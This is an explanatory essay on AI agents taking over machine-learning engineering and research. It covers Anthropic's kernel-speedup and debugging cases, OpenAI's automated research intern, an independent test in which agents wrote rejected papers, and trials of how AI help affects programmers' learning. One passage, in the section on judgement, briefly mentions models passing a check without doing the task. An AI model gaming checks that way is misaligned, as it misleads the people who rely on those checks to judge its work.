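Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a task that the company gives each new model. The model must speed up code that trains a small network, and the code must still pass the same correctness tests. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

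Such a speed-up isn't possible on a real training run that engineers have already tuned. A run that uses 40 per cent of its chips' peak speed can become at most two and a half times as fast, unless it does less arithmetic. Still, the figure suggests that the skill of writing fast code for a given chip, which FlashAttention's developers had to relearn with every chip generation, is becoming less scarce. The task suits an agent well because every attempt produces a running time and a pass or fail result.

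Anthropic also describes a debugging case in which a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found that a single obscure debugging flag caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days. This is one success that the company chose to publish, but the SmolLM3 team used the same method to find its slow data loader.

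OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target, for March 2028, is a system that Fortune (2026) describes as able to set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

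OpenAI also reported 3.1 workdays of agent work for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still decide what to do, and the agents take on limited pieces of the work.

### Good engineering, rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test that separates engineering from research. Two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each worked on the central question of a different unpublished paper. One question was about controlling a language model's persona, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the language model, and separate credit for experiments. Researchers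 who wrote the original papers then judged the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents handled all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. The only fault they couldn't get past was a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

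The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible ideas, close to the original authors' starting ideas, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their money unspent. When automatic reviewers criticised the papers, the agents mostly added caveats instead of running a better experiment.

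The evidence is two papers written by an agent. The graders knew this and had already answered the question their own way. To check whether the model or its software caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, and nearly all the same failures recurred.

These failures are familiar from the advice on ablations. An agent that gives up an idea after an underpowered test has not compared its result with the noise. The agents could do the work that changes with every framework, but they failed at this general skill, which is as old as any in this history and has hardly changed since 2019.

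### Does judgement gain value or follow?

One reading of this evidence is that automation replaces tied knowledge first and makes judgement more valuable. Suppose a project takes an engineer 32 hours of coding and running experiments and 8 hours of deciding what to test and what to believe. If agents make the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 11.2 hours, and she spends 71 per cent of that time on judgement. Even if the coding and experiments took no time, she could finish only five projects in the time one used to take. Saving an hour of judgement or avoiding a bad project is then worth much more than before.

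The best evidence for this reading is the contrast Kirgis and colleagues found and AutoRL's 20 refinements. But the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that people with good judgement will earn more. If a laboratory wants only as many projects as before, it needs 28 per cent of the engineers' time, and the engineers it no longer needs will compete for the same work. The reading depends on demand for experiments growing at least as fast as agents reduce the engineering time each one takes, and none of these studies measures that demand.

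The other reading is that AI will soon take over judgement as well, so that all hands-on skill loses value together. Anthropic describes both possibilities and gives the most direct evidence for this one. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher went in an unhelpful direction, showed models only what had happened before, and asked for the next step. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better. Anthropic's best model beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

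The increase is about 17 of the 129 moments. Anthropic acknowledges that it picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so 64 per cent doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than its researchers. The trend is more informative, although a judge model from the same family as the models it compares may favour their style.

In another experiment Anthropic describes, agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best the strong model could do. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

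Kirgis and colleagues also found that automatic reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later, and that the agents' own reviewer never accepted a paper. If such reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a reward to train agents to have better judgement. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

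Neither reading quite fits what agents have done so far. Claude found one bad flag among many settings, but the agents failed to judge whether a small experiment proved anything. Both tasks are general craft, but they seem to differ in how quickly and clearly an agent can tell whether it has succeeded. An agent can see that a job has stopped crashing, that code passes its tests in less time, or that a grader marks a known answer correctly, but there is no similar signal when someone abandons a good idea too early.

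If this is right, skills with a fast, automatic check will become less scarce first, whether they are tied or general. Restarting runs, repairing environments, tuning a learning rate and speeding up kernels would be among the early ones. Choosing the check, and noticing when a model can pass it without doing the task, would stay scarce longer. Many tied skills have fast checks, so the first reading will often be right about which skills lose their scarcity first, while the second may still be right about how long the others keep it. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, which should give a better idea of the gap.

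### Learning a skill while an agent does the work

People who direct agents need enough skill to notice when the agents are wrong, and most engineers gained that skill by doing the work that agents now take over. Researchers can test whether people can still learn it with an agent's help.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two Trio tasks, using instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

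The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower. The Decoder estimates the group averages from the paper's charts at about 50 and 65 per cent. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010), but with 26 people in each group, its true size could be from about 1 to 7 points. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time either. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the result goes against his employer's interest.

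The gap was widest on debugging questions. The typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors during the tasks, and the typical programmer with it ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without the assistant learned more because they solved their errors themselves. The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers with the assistant by how they had used it.

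| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

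Participants who kept asking for explanations did about as well as the group without AI. These groups were very small, and participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious or able to begin with.

Other studies have similar findings, and the cause is similarly uncertain. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people without AI before and after a stage in which some could ask it for help. People asked more often when help cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was removed, though they may have asked because they were struggling. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose activity looked more like AI use improved more slowly, except for those who also appeared on the rosters of two elite contests.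 The study suggests that contests which forbid AI select people who use it to support their own practice rather than replace it.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that people in controlled experiments repeatedly do better work with AI but show flat or reduced skill without it, depending on how they use the help. It adds that this does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale, because companies' usage records show what people produce but not what they have learned.

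None of these studies involved training a neural network. The trial lasted about an hour and mostly measured knowledge of one library, Trio, which is tied knowledge that an agent can supply. A programmer who never learns Trio may lose little. The debugging result is more worrying for machine learning, where faults are often silent and a person learns to suspect them only after seeing several. Anand's more experienced participants had at least nine months of practice, and nobody has tested what they would have learned by watching an agent for that long. Shen and Tamkin expect more harm to learning from agents that need less input than a chat assistant.

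An agent's records could also help beginners. AutoRL stores the evidence for each diagnosis, the objections to it and what happened after each change, including the changes it withdrew. Papers usually leave this out. A beginner who reads such a record and tries to predict the next decision is more like the people who asked for explanations than those who only pasted code.

Beginners also need a place to practise. The Information reports that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, and that internships there are likely to be scarce. Brown is only one researcher, and he is judging his own company's product. But if other laboratories also choose models over interns, fewer people will see a large training run fail, and those who already have may stay hard to replace for some time, as Flash programmers did when newcomers stopped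 learning Flash.
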